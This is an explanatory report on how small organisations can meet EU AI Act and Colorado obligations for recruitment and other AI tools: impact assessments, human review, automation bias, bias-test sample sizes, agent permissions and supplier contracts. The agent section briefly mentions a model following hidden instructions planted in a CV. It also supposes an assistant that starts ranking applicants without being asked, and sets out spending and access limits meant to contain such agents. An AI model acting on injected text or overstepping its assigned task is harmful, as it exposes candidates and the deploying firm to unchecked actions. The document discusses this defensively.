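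Noticing an incident is harder than reporting it. Three consultants may each see one woman who took parental leave placed near the bottom of the tool's ranking and think nothing of it. If all three record it in a shared list, the owner can see the pattern and take it to the supplier. The list cannot prove that the tool discriminates, which takes proper testing, but it costs almost nothing and could lead somebody to do the testing.

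Complaints have to reach someone who can act on them. A recruitment agency that uses a model to score CVs needs one address for complaints, one person who reads them, and a consultant who rereads the CV without seeing the score. Data protection law already gives people the right to ask for the data an organisation holds on them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The agency can handle these requests in the same way as complaints.

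Rejected candidates may also ask for an explanation under Article 86. Slides from the Council of the EU support the view that this right has no practical effect until the high-risk rules start. After that, the agency can explain which criteria it set, what part the score played and why the consultant did not take the candidate further. But it cannot explain why the model gave a score of 41 rather than 60 unless the supplier tells it.

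### Impact assessments

The agency does not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, but it probably does have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required these for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018, and software that scores job applicants is close to a standard example. An owner who worries about the AI Act's assessment may be overlooking this one, which is due now rather than in December 2027.

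For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025 about how they carry out these assessments. Half began with a threshold check, a few questions to decide whether a full assessment was necessary. Few followed an established method, and organisations mostly adapted the process to their own needs. One interviewee reported about four major assessments and 20 to 30 minor ones. This is fairly good news for a small firm, because a short assessment in its own words would not be unusual.

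The comparison has limits. The interviewees had four to 29 years of experience, whereas the agency's office manager would be writing a first assessment with none. The study did not look at small firms separately, so it cannot show how many of them skip the assessment. Even the professionals felt that assessments tended to neglect the interests of the people whose data were involved, and they worried about fatigue as the number of required assessments grew.

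At the agency, a sufficient assessment would cover what the tool does, what data it uses and why, whether the agency could manage with less data or without the ranking, which candidates could lose out, and what the agency will do about that. Whoever writes it should ask two or three past candidates what would worry them, since the professionals say this step is usually missing. Four to six pages should be enough. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, runs to 64 pages, and the data protection assessment itself starts on page 20, so a 12-person firm that opened it first might well give up.

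A small state school that uses AI to score entrance exams does have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, and the Dutch pilots give some idea of what that involves. In 15 projects, staff from different parts of an organisation worked through a questionnaire with a moderator. According to Straatman and colleagues, sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised and valued the discussion. But they found the process slow at times, struggled to involve everyone whose role was needed, and did not always know when an answer was good enough. The report calls an independent moderator crucial and suggests a shared pool of trainers for smaller government bodies.

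These results probably make the method look better than it is. The participants were volunteers with outside guidance, and Utrecht University designed the questionnaire, ran half the programme and co-wrote the report. The ministry first invited only municipalities, received too few applications, and still had trouble finding participants after opening the pilots to other public bodies. Several organisations wanted to take part but were too short of staff to do so before 2024. A small school is more like the bodies that stayed away than those that took part. It could ask a neighbouring school to lend a moderator, or share the work with schools that use the same scoring tool, as the report recommends for municipalities with the same algorithm.

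The AI Office's questionnaire is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the office published it on 16 November 2026, with notes on who must do the assessment and when, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. An online version will follow once the text is final, and deployers will then have to use the template.

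The school would therefore waste effort if it polished its own document now. But it can start collecting the facts, because the draft's questions follow the order of Article 27(1). Free tools can help it think through the risks. For example, the Catalan data protection authority has released a desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right affected (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The school would still have to transfer its answers to the official form.

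The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. It said it would aim for a balance of types and sizes if it had to choose among volunteers. The test should show how long the form takes and where people get stuck, provided some volunteers have no legal department.

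## Can a small deployer supervise an AI system and test it for errors and bias?

The agency's 77 hours of first-year work do not include supervising the CV tool or testing it. A firm of 12 can supervise the tool properly if the owner sets time aside, and it can find common errors with a few hours of testing. Bias is harder to establish because the agency sees too few applicants for any one kind of job to tell whether a difference in results between groups is due to bias or chance.

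### What counts as supervision

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the agency to assign human oversight but does not describe the overseer's daily work. Article 14, which governs how providers design high-risk systems, gives more detail. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much.

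Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces an earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained in the review, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went in, and the main factors behind it.

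Suppose a recruiter in Denver gets a complaint from a rejected candidate whom the software scored at 41. To review the decision in this sense, she has to read the CV, know what the score measures, and be free to put the candidate forward anyway. Confirming the rejection after only rechecking the score does not count.

In Colorado a person can ask for this review only after an adverse outcome, and the deployer owes it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill does not define that phrase and leaves the attorney general to write rules by 1 January 2027. A small firm would struggle to argue that rereading one CV is commercially unreasonable. The EU duty is broader because it covers the operation of a high-risk system whether or not anyone complains. Neither law requires a full review of every applicant. At three minutes each, reviewing 300 CVs would take 15 hours and leave the agency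 little reason to use the tool.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Colorado's rule against defaulting to an AI system's output is aimed at automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the agency's situation. The researchers gave 528 people invented vacancies in 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview, usually with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations, and in some scenarios made them favour white candidates or non-white ones. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants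 chose both groups at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring or of AI made no difference. Even people who thought the recommendations poor or unimportant followed them in some circumstances.

The researchers matched the candidates closely on qualifications, so a participant who followed the software rarely made a visibly bad choice. The bias showed up only across many decisions. A supervisor at a small firm sees decisions one at a time, so they would also have difficulty noticing it.

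Professional recruiters did better in a field study. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to searching the CV database. The recruiters could not see names, photos or gender. The table gives the rate at which women appeared on each list divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

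| How the list came about | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' picks from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched as well | 0.85 |

Jobindex did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the job looked, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect different jobs. The evidence that recruiters improved on the software's ranking is stronger. In the vacancies where they used the list, its unchecked top would have scored 0.71, against 0.85 for the people they contacted. Much of that gain came from candidates the recruiters found by searching after they had seen the list, and consultants who open only the software's top 20 would miss that part. The ratios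 compare women and men across all CVs online and do not adjust for qualifications, so 0.70 does not by itself prove discrimination.

The two studies may differ partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result.

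However, expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Most suppliers would probably not tolerate an error rate of 12 in 40, but the radiologists had strong professional reasons to look carefully.

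Supervision also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The agency can cheaply reduce the effort involved. If a consultant has to log into a second system to see the CV behind a score, she will look less often, so the owner should ask for the CV and the score on the same screen. Overruling the tool should not require a written justification unless accepting its ranking requires one too.

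### When one person does the work and checks it

Many small organisations have nobody to act as a separate reviewer. A self-employed recruiter who uses the same CV tool chooses the criteria, reads the ranking, calls the candidates and supervises the system. Neither Colorado's definition nor Article 26 requires a second person. (The AI Act does generally require two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, which few small firms use.)

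A recruiter who works alone has the authority to overrule an AI tool that ranks candidates, and she knows the vacancy better than any outside reviewer. But she bought the tool to save the time a proper check takes, and she has no colleague to ask why she skipped the check. Once she has seen the ranking, she also cannot judge the candidates independently of it.

The recruiter will find some errors more easily than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, which appear in the output, from errors of omission, which leave something out. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Similarly, the recruiter can easily spot an unsuitable person in the top 20, but she won't see a good candidate ranked 140th.

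A ranked pile of CVs has one advantage over a legal draft: it is finite, so the person hiring can recheck part of it and learn something about the rest. Suppose 5% of the candidates below her cut-off for each vacancy deserved a call. If she reads ten of those CVs, picked at random, she has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding at least one such candidate. If she does this for ten vacancies, her chance of finding at least one overall rises above 99%. At three minutes a CV, this takes half an hour per vacancy.

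She should read the ten CVs with the scores hidden and write down whom she would call before she opens the ranking, then compare her notes with the tool's list. The agency's nine consultants can do the same for one another, and a consultant who has not seen the ranking is a better checker than the one who ran it.

### Tests for common errors

An office manager can test a chatbot in an afternoon by collecting 30 questions that customers have asked, writing down the right answers, and putting the questions to the chatbot. If the chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is about 96%.

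When a test of n questions finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty correct answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and a small firm would need 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. It should focus its questions on topics where mistakes would do the most harm, such as fees, deadlines and cancellation terms, and repeat the test after major updates.

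### How many applicants a bias test needs

Suppose the CV tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The usual formula for the number of applicants needed in each group to detect such a gap is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the tool treats both groups equally. The value z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance, known as power, of detecting a gap that really exists. The calculation is then

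n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 290

so the agency needs about 290 men and 290 women.

If the agency has 100 men and 100 women, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.37/100), or 6.1 percentage points. The power is the share of a standard normal distribution below 0.10/0.061 − 1.96 = −0.32, or about 38%. More often than not, the agency would therefore test a tool with a serious problem and find no significant gap. Even if it observed 30 men and 20 women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −2 to +22 points, which includes zero.

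Smaller gaps and more selective tools need far larger numbers.

| Selection rates in the two groups | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 |
| 8% and 5.3% | 1,370 |
| 30% and 27% | 3,550 |

The 8% and 5.3% are the shares of men and women the tool would select if 150 of each applied for one job and it put 12 men and 8 women in its top 20. Women would be a third less likely to make the list, as in the first row, but the agency would need results from several such vacancies to show that the gap was unlikely to be chance.

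Simple tests for bias can be unreliable with small samples. US regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. With 100 people in each of two groups, a fair tool that selects a quarter of people would fail this test by chance about one time in three.

If the agency pools all its vacancies for the year, the combined shortlisting rates can mislead. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply for the warehouse and 80 of 100 women for the office, the combined rates are 26% for men and 14% for women, although the tool treated them identically in each kind of job. The agency therefore has to compare men and women separately for each kind of job, which again leaves it with smaller samples.

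Larger organisations can also have too few cases to test for bias. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit at Stanford of a model that helps doctors decide which patients need to discuss their future care. The auditors had 225 patients in hospital medicine. They found that the model's positive predictions were much less reliable for one group of Hispanic or Latino patients, but for many other groups they had fewer than ten patients to include in the calculation and could draw no conclusion.

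If ten agencies, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, pooled their data, they would have a roughly 70% chance of detecting a five-point gap in shortlisting rates, provided they use the same tool for similar jobs. They need to share only counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates by job type, not the CVs. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools allow employers to use pooled data in some circumstances. The tool's provider is even better placed to run the test because it can draw on applications from all its customers.

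Testing for bias also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't consider it. Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names, using a list built from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender. A 12-person agency has no such list, and it would be reckless to guess ethnicity from surnames. According to EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added an Article 4a on bias detection. The agency should check the article's conditions before it collects sensitive data for a test.

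The agency can use matched pairs to test the effect of its own criteria, which a provider's test will not show. The office manager takes 20 invented CVs and makes a copy of each that differs in one respect, for example a two-year career break. She runs both versions through the tool with the agency's usual settings. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, 20 pairs can reveal a bias that hundreds of real applications might not. Suppose the version with the break scores lower in 15 of the 20 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The test finds only the biases somebody thinks to look for, and invented CVs may differ from real ones in ways that matter, but it takes only about a day.

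### How many hospitals test their own tools

Even hospitals, which have far more staff than small deployers, often do not test the predictive models they use to estimate, for example, which patients will deteriorate. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues used the answers of 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger hospital system.

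The gap was wider in the 2024 wave. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested most or all of their models.

| Type of test and hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Accuracy, members of a hospital system | 66% | 76% |
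| Bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |
| Bias, members of a hospital system | 46% | 62% |

Size alone made less difference. In 2024, 52% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had tested most or all of their models for bias, compared with 61% of those with more than 400. A small hospital that belongs to a system can presumably use the system's central team, while an independent one must find its own analysts. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed answered.

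In the 2025 wave, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, up from less than half that share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Their analysis covers adoption and use, not testing. The most common use is writing up consultations, and a written note is harder to score than a yes-or-no prediction.

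Even an independent hospital has advantages over the agency. It usually has somebody who understands statistics, and it can find out whether a patient flagged by the model later deteriorated, whereas the agency never learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. If about seven in ten independent hospitals that use these models have not tested most of them for bias, a rule expecting every small deployer to do so would mostly produce documents that change nothing in daily practice.

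### Agents that act faster than a person can check

The discussion so far has assumed that the software produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading a mailbox, replying to candidates and booking interviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who watches and steps in, and one over the loop, who sets the aims and reviews overall results. It notes that all three forms of oversight were designed for systems that give their output to a person.

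If the agency connects its general assistant to the shared mailbox and the assistant sends a message every ten seconds, it will send 360 an hour. A consultant who needs 30 seconds to read each one can check only 120. If the assistant has to wait for her, it saves little time, so the agency has to decide in advance what the assistant can do without her.

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Setting |
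|---|---|---|
| Read CVs and calendars | A leak, no | Open vacancies only |
| Draft emails | Yes | Allow |
| Book an interview slot | Yes, with an apology | Allow up to 20 a day |
| Send a message to a candidate | No | A person approves it, except for fixed templates |
| Reject a candidate | Rarely | A person reads the CV first |
| Buy job advertisements | Rarely | Approval above €50, and €200 a month at most |
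| Delete or export records | No | No access |

Narrow permissions provide most of the protection. The agent should have its own account, with access to one mailbox and the current vacancies. If it runs under the owner's login, it can do whatever the owner can, including emptying the candidate database. The limits should be set in the mailbox, the database and the payment card as well as in the agent's instructions, because a model can misread its instructions or follow hidden ones in a CV. If the account has no right to delete records, the agent cannot delete them even if this happens.

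A spending limit caps the loss from mistakes that nobody notices in time. If an agent with no limit bought a €2 advertisement every minute from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, the bill would be €7,440. With the limit in the table, it would be €200. Many agents also cost money each time they run, so the agency needs a second cap on the supplier's charges.

Approvals work only if there are few of them. A consultant who gets 100 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, just as people accept wrong suggestions when checking takes effort. The agency should require approval only for steps it cannot undo, and each request should show what the agent is about to do and the evidence for it. Somebody in the office should also know how to disable the agent's account, and should test this once before the agent starts work.

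The case for these limits is based more on reasoning and ordinary practice with staff accounts and company cards than on trials with agents in small firms. An organisation with no technical staff can set them if the software it buys allows it.

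## What does a small deployer need from its supplier?

The agency can limit an AI agent only if the supplier provides the controls, and many of the agency's other duties depend on the supplier too. It can't follow instructions that nobody has written or explain scores that only the supplier understands.

The table shows what a deployer has to find out about a CV-ranking tool and what the law requires the tool's provider to hand over. The EU rules apply from 2 December 2027. The Colorado rules apply from 1 January 2027 and would cover the recruiter in Denver.

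| The deployer's task | What it needs to know | What an EU provider owes | What a Colorado developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool as intended | Intended and excluded uses | The intended purpose | Intended uses and known harmful ones |
| Train staff | Known limits | Accuracy figures and foreseeable risks | Known limitations and risks |
| Supervise the tool | How to read and overrule a score | Oversight measures and help with interpretation | Instructions for monitoring and human review |
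| Watch for bias | Test results by group | Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Nothing specific |
| Explain a decision | The tool's role and the data behind it | Information that helps to explain output, where applicable | Whatever the deployer needs for its notices |
| Notice changes | What changed, and when | Changes planned at the original assessment | Direct notice of material updates |

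### What suppliers must hand over

In the EU, this information comes in the instructions for use, which Article 13 of the AI Act requires with every high-risk system. These must be clear enough for the deployer to understand. For the agency, they are weakest on bias, because the provider must include results for groups such as women or older applicants only where appropriate. A firm of 12 sees too few applicants to test for bias convincingly itself, so it should ask for those results before it buys.

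Deployers may never receive instructions for some tools. The exemption for systems already on the market covers providers as well as deployers, so the supplier of the agency's 2025 tool owes nothing under Article 13 unless the design changes significantly. Data protection law still gives the agency some leverage. If the supplier handles candidates' data on the agency's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that obliges the supplier to help with the agency's data protection impact assessment. The owner can cite that obligation when asking for information the assessment needs.

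Article 53 requires companies that build general-purpose models, such as the one inside the agency's assistant, to document the model's capabilities and limits for firms that build products on it, and to publish a summary of the training content. A firm that only uses the finished product gets the public summary but has no right to the fuller documentation. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, argue that a deployer can rely on this summary and has to document only the layers it controls. For the agency's chatbot, that means the web pages it draws its answers from. If a client sends a questionnaire about the model's training data, the agency can reasonably refer the client to the summary.

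Section 6-1-1702 of the law that Colorado's legislature passed this year requires developers to give deployers documents they can reasonably understand. A developer who withholds information that a deployer needs for its notices must tell the deployer so. After an adverse decision, a recruiter using the tool has to make details such as its version and data sources available only to the extent that the developer supplied them, so she isn't responsible for details the developer left out.

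The Colorado list still has gaps. It covers known limitations, so a developer who never tested for bias has little to disclose. A recruiter who reviews a decision must also understand the main factors behind the score, but the list doesn't include them. And the developer must provide documents only for tools that it marketed, configured or sold for consequential decisions, which leaves out most general assistants.

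### Updates the customer does not see

Suppliers of online software can change it overnight, and even an improvement can cause trouble. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first supplier updates its model to make it more accurate for elderly patients, the meaning of the scores shifts slightly, and the alarm system may get worse even though nobody changed it. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input for the series.

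Paul and Nandy describe a similar hypothetical case in which a company updates the documents its advice chatbot searches. The chatbot's rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%, but this does not trigger a new assessment because the model itself is unchanged.

According to Schnurr, the AI Act barely addresses how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. Article 13 requires the provider to describe changes it planned when it first assessed the system, but doesn't clearly require it to email deployers on the day a new version goes live. Colorado's rule is better for small deployers. A developer must notify each deployer of material updates within a reasonable time, and public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they have been published. The rule covers new default settings as well as new models, if the developer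 should know that they are likely to affect results materially. It excludes cosmetic changes and minor bug fixes.

EU data protection law fills a small part of this gap. A supplier must inform the agency before passing candidates' data to a different model company, and the agency can object, but the law doesn't require this notice for a new version from the same company. The agency can watch for changes itself by keeping the 20 invented CVs from its bias test and running them through the tool every month. If the scores shift by much, the office manager asks the supplier why. The check takes perhaps half an hour.

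### How a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

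Once the high-risk rules apply, a firm that meets any of the three conditions must produce technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in the EU database. For hiring systems, the provider can do the assessment itself, but this requires knowing how the system was built, and the agency doesn't know that.

The original provider therefore has to help. In July 2026 the European Union spelled out that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

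If the agency puts its logo on its ready-made chatbot and calls it Julia, Article 25 doesn't apply, because a chatbot that answers questions about office hours is not high-risk. The agency may still become an ordinary provider, but that would change little, because the supplier's notice already covers the main extra duty.

The logo matters more on the CV tool, because if the supplier lets customers brand the page where candidates apply, the agency could put its name on a high-risk system without realising it. The article lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract, so the agency should ask for a sentence confirming that the supplier remains the provider.

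**Fine-tuning a model.** A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, meaning it trains the model further on its own examples, can become the provider of the new model, but the threshold is far beyond a small firm's reach. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a modification is significant enough to make the firm a provider when it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

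Suppose the agency's IT contractor takes a free model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trains it on 5,000 old job advertisements. These contain about 5 million tokens, or word fragments, and the contractor runs through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the job needs about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations,

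which is some 46,000 times below the lower threshold. Even a firm that crossed it would have duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's briefing. The agency may still count as provider of the finished drafting tool, and would then probably have to mark its output in a machine-readable format. That is a good reason to buy such a tool rather than build one.

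Fine-tuning the CV tool is riskier, because the tool is already high-risk. Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. In his example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to pick staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes probably make the retailer the provider.

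Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as using the tool for every vacancy in the company, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's own settings menu. The classification depends largely on how much the provider's original assessment covered. The agency should therefore ask which changes the assessment covers, and stay within the settings that the supplier offers.

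**Ranking candidates with the general assistant** is the most likely way for the agency to become a provider, since it takes no technical skill. According to DLA Piper (2026), the user of a general tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot determines its specific use, and may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. As with the CV tool, having a consultant take the final decision doesn't change this.

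If the agency sets up a standing prompt that takes a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, it has fairly clearly changed the assistant's purpose. Schnurr is less sure about staff who rank candidates by hand but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience. He has the same doubt about teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers but mark the exams themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, which he thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

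The AI Act is also a poor fit for agents. If the agency's assistant with access to the mailbox starts sorting applications by how promising they look, without being asked, nobody has deliberately changed its purpose. Until there is clearer guidance, the agency's one page of rules should forbid using the general assistant to rank or score people, and the agent's settings should block it too.

The exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk use hurts the agency most here. If a consultant ignores the supplier's ban, the agency could end up with a provider's duties and no right to documents or testing access. But excluding high-risk use in the terms of service may not protect the supplier either. According to Freshfields, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification this way under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, because its instructions, advertising and technical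 documentation also define the intended purpose. If the supplier's website promotes the assistant for screening CVs, the agency could argue that the supplier was the provider of a high-risk system all along, so the office manager should save a copy of that page.

Colorado treats the same conduct more leniently. A business that develops or adapts a tool for internal purposes, and doesn't offer it to others for consequential decisions, is not a developer. The Denver recruiter who ranks candidates with a general assistant would probably still owe notices and human review as a deployer, but she would not have to document the model.

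### What small customers can get from a contract

A small deployer has to use its contract to get any information that the law does not guarantee, and the standard terms favour the supplier. According to the trade publication Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its output and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the agency pays €25 a month for each of 12 assistant licences, the cap is €3,600. If the assistant's error cost a client €30,000 and the agency was at fault, the client could recover the full loss from the agency, but the agency could recover at most €3,600 from the supplier.

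Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, which rates contracts. Of the AI contracts in TermScout's study, 92% claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%. According to a compilation by Sneider, the same study found that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability and 33% offered to cover customers against intellectual property claims. These figures don't show what customers got when they asked for better terms, and there is little evidence on that for small firms.

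The limited evidence suggests that customers who spend more get better terms. Customers on more expensive enterprise plans can get higher liability caps, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It adds that customers may have to indemnify suppliers against claims arising from the customers' own use. Business Law Today (2024) recommends buyer-friendly AI terms for businesses that buy at enterprise level or spend a material amount. A contents list in ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) puts audit rights and change management among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties among those still in dispute. ThoughtRiver sells contract software, and its customers are probably larger than the agency. A right to audit the supplier would also be of little use to a firm that could not afford an auditor.

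The agency is therefore better off choosing between suppliers than negotiating with one. Before it buys, it can send three or four suppliers the same short email asking for the instructions for use, the latest bias results, a way to export logs and direct notice of updates. A supplier can send every customer the same answers, so a refusal is informative. A monthly subscription is also better than a discounted three-year contract, because the agency can leave if an update makes the tool worse. Groups of buyers can sometimes negotiate shared contracts.

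The EU's planned help with contracts is for providers of high-risk systems, not the organisations that deploy them. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and assistance the provider will get. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers, and the July text adds AI models to Article 25(4). The AI Office may publish free model contract terms for these agreements. They would help the builder of the CV tool deal with the company whose model it uses, but would not help the agency deal with the builder.

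Colorado law limits how developers and deployers can allocate liability by contract. Under section 6-1-1707, a court that hears a discrimination claim must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. Suppose a rejected candidate wins $40,000, and the court finds the developer 70% at fault for a biased model and the recruiter 30% at fault for never looking below the top 20 candidates. The developer's share is $28,000 and the recruiter's is $12,000. Many developers would prefer a clause that makes the customer pay the full amount, but the law voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own discrimination. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, advise businesses to review their AI contracts immediately because of this change.

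The protection ends if the recruiter departs from the system's intended use. If she ranks candidates with an assistant that its developer never offered for that purpose, the developer is not liable under the section, and an indemnity protecting the developer can be valid if it met its documentation duties. It is also unclear whether the ban covers liability caps, because it applies to clauses that have the effect of holding a party harmless but does not otherwise restrict commercial terms. The AI Act contains no comparable ban.

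### Safe settings by default

Much of this paperwork would be unnecessary if the supplier switched on the tool's safer options by default. A small firm will probably keep the settings it receives, because nobody there has time to study them. The supplier can most easily prevent harm from unsafe settings, because it can change a setting once for all its customers.

For the agency, sensible defaults would include:

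- The CV tool shows the CV before the score and adds ten random CVs from below the cut-off to each shortlist.
- It keeps logs for six months and emails customers about new versions.
- The assistant does not use customers' data for training, and warns anyone who asks it to rank job applicants.

EU legislators have already followed this approach in the new ban on sexual images made without consent, where the safeguards expected of providers could include output filters and refusal training.

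Suppliers have several objections. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company selling access to a general model may find it difficult or impossible to monitor what all its customers do with it. Demands for information can also threaten trade secrets, and suppliers may stop offering their products for high-risk uses if the duties seem excessive or unclear. According to Stanford Law School, some also argue that AI output is too unpredictable for firm warranties. A supplier's withdrawal from high-risk uses would hurt the agency, because its staff could still paste CVs into an assistant whose supplier had excluded recruitment and owed no help.

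Schnurr presents withdrawal as a possibility but gives no example. His objections also apply more to disclosure than to defaults. A supplier can switch on a setting without revealing how its model works or watching its customers, and a customer with good reasons can switch it off. Defaults have drawbacks too. A general assistant that refused to compare CVs with a job description would frustrate job seekers trying to improve their applications, so a warning suits it better than a block. A specialised recruitment tool can be stricter, since its supplier knows what customers use it for. But hiding the score until a consultant has opened the CV makes the tool slower, and a supplier that does this alone may lose customers to a faster rival. A common standard for recruitment tools would remove that disadvantage.

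## How have small firms responded to management-system standards?

A common standard for recruitment tools would govern a product. Small firms have far more experience with management-system standards, which prescribe how an organisation runs its work. The best known is ISO 9001 for quality, first published in 1987 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO launched a new edition in September 2026 (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). Similar standards cover environmental management (ISO 14001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and, since December 2023, AI (ISO/IEC 42001).

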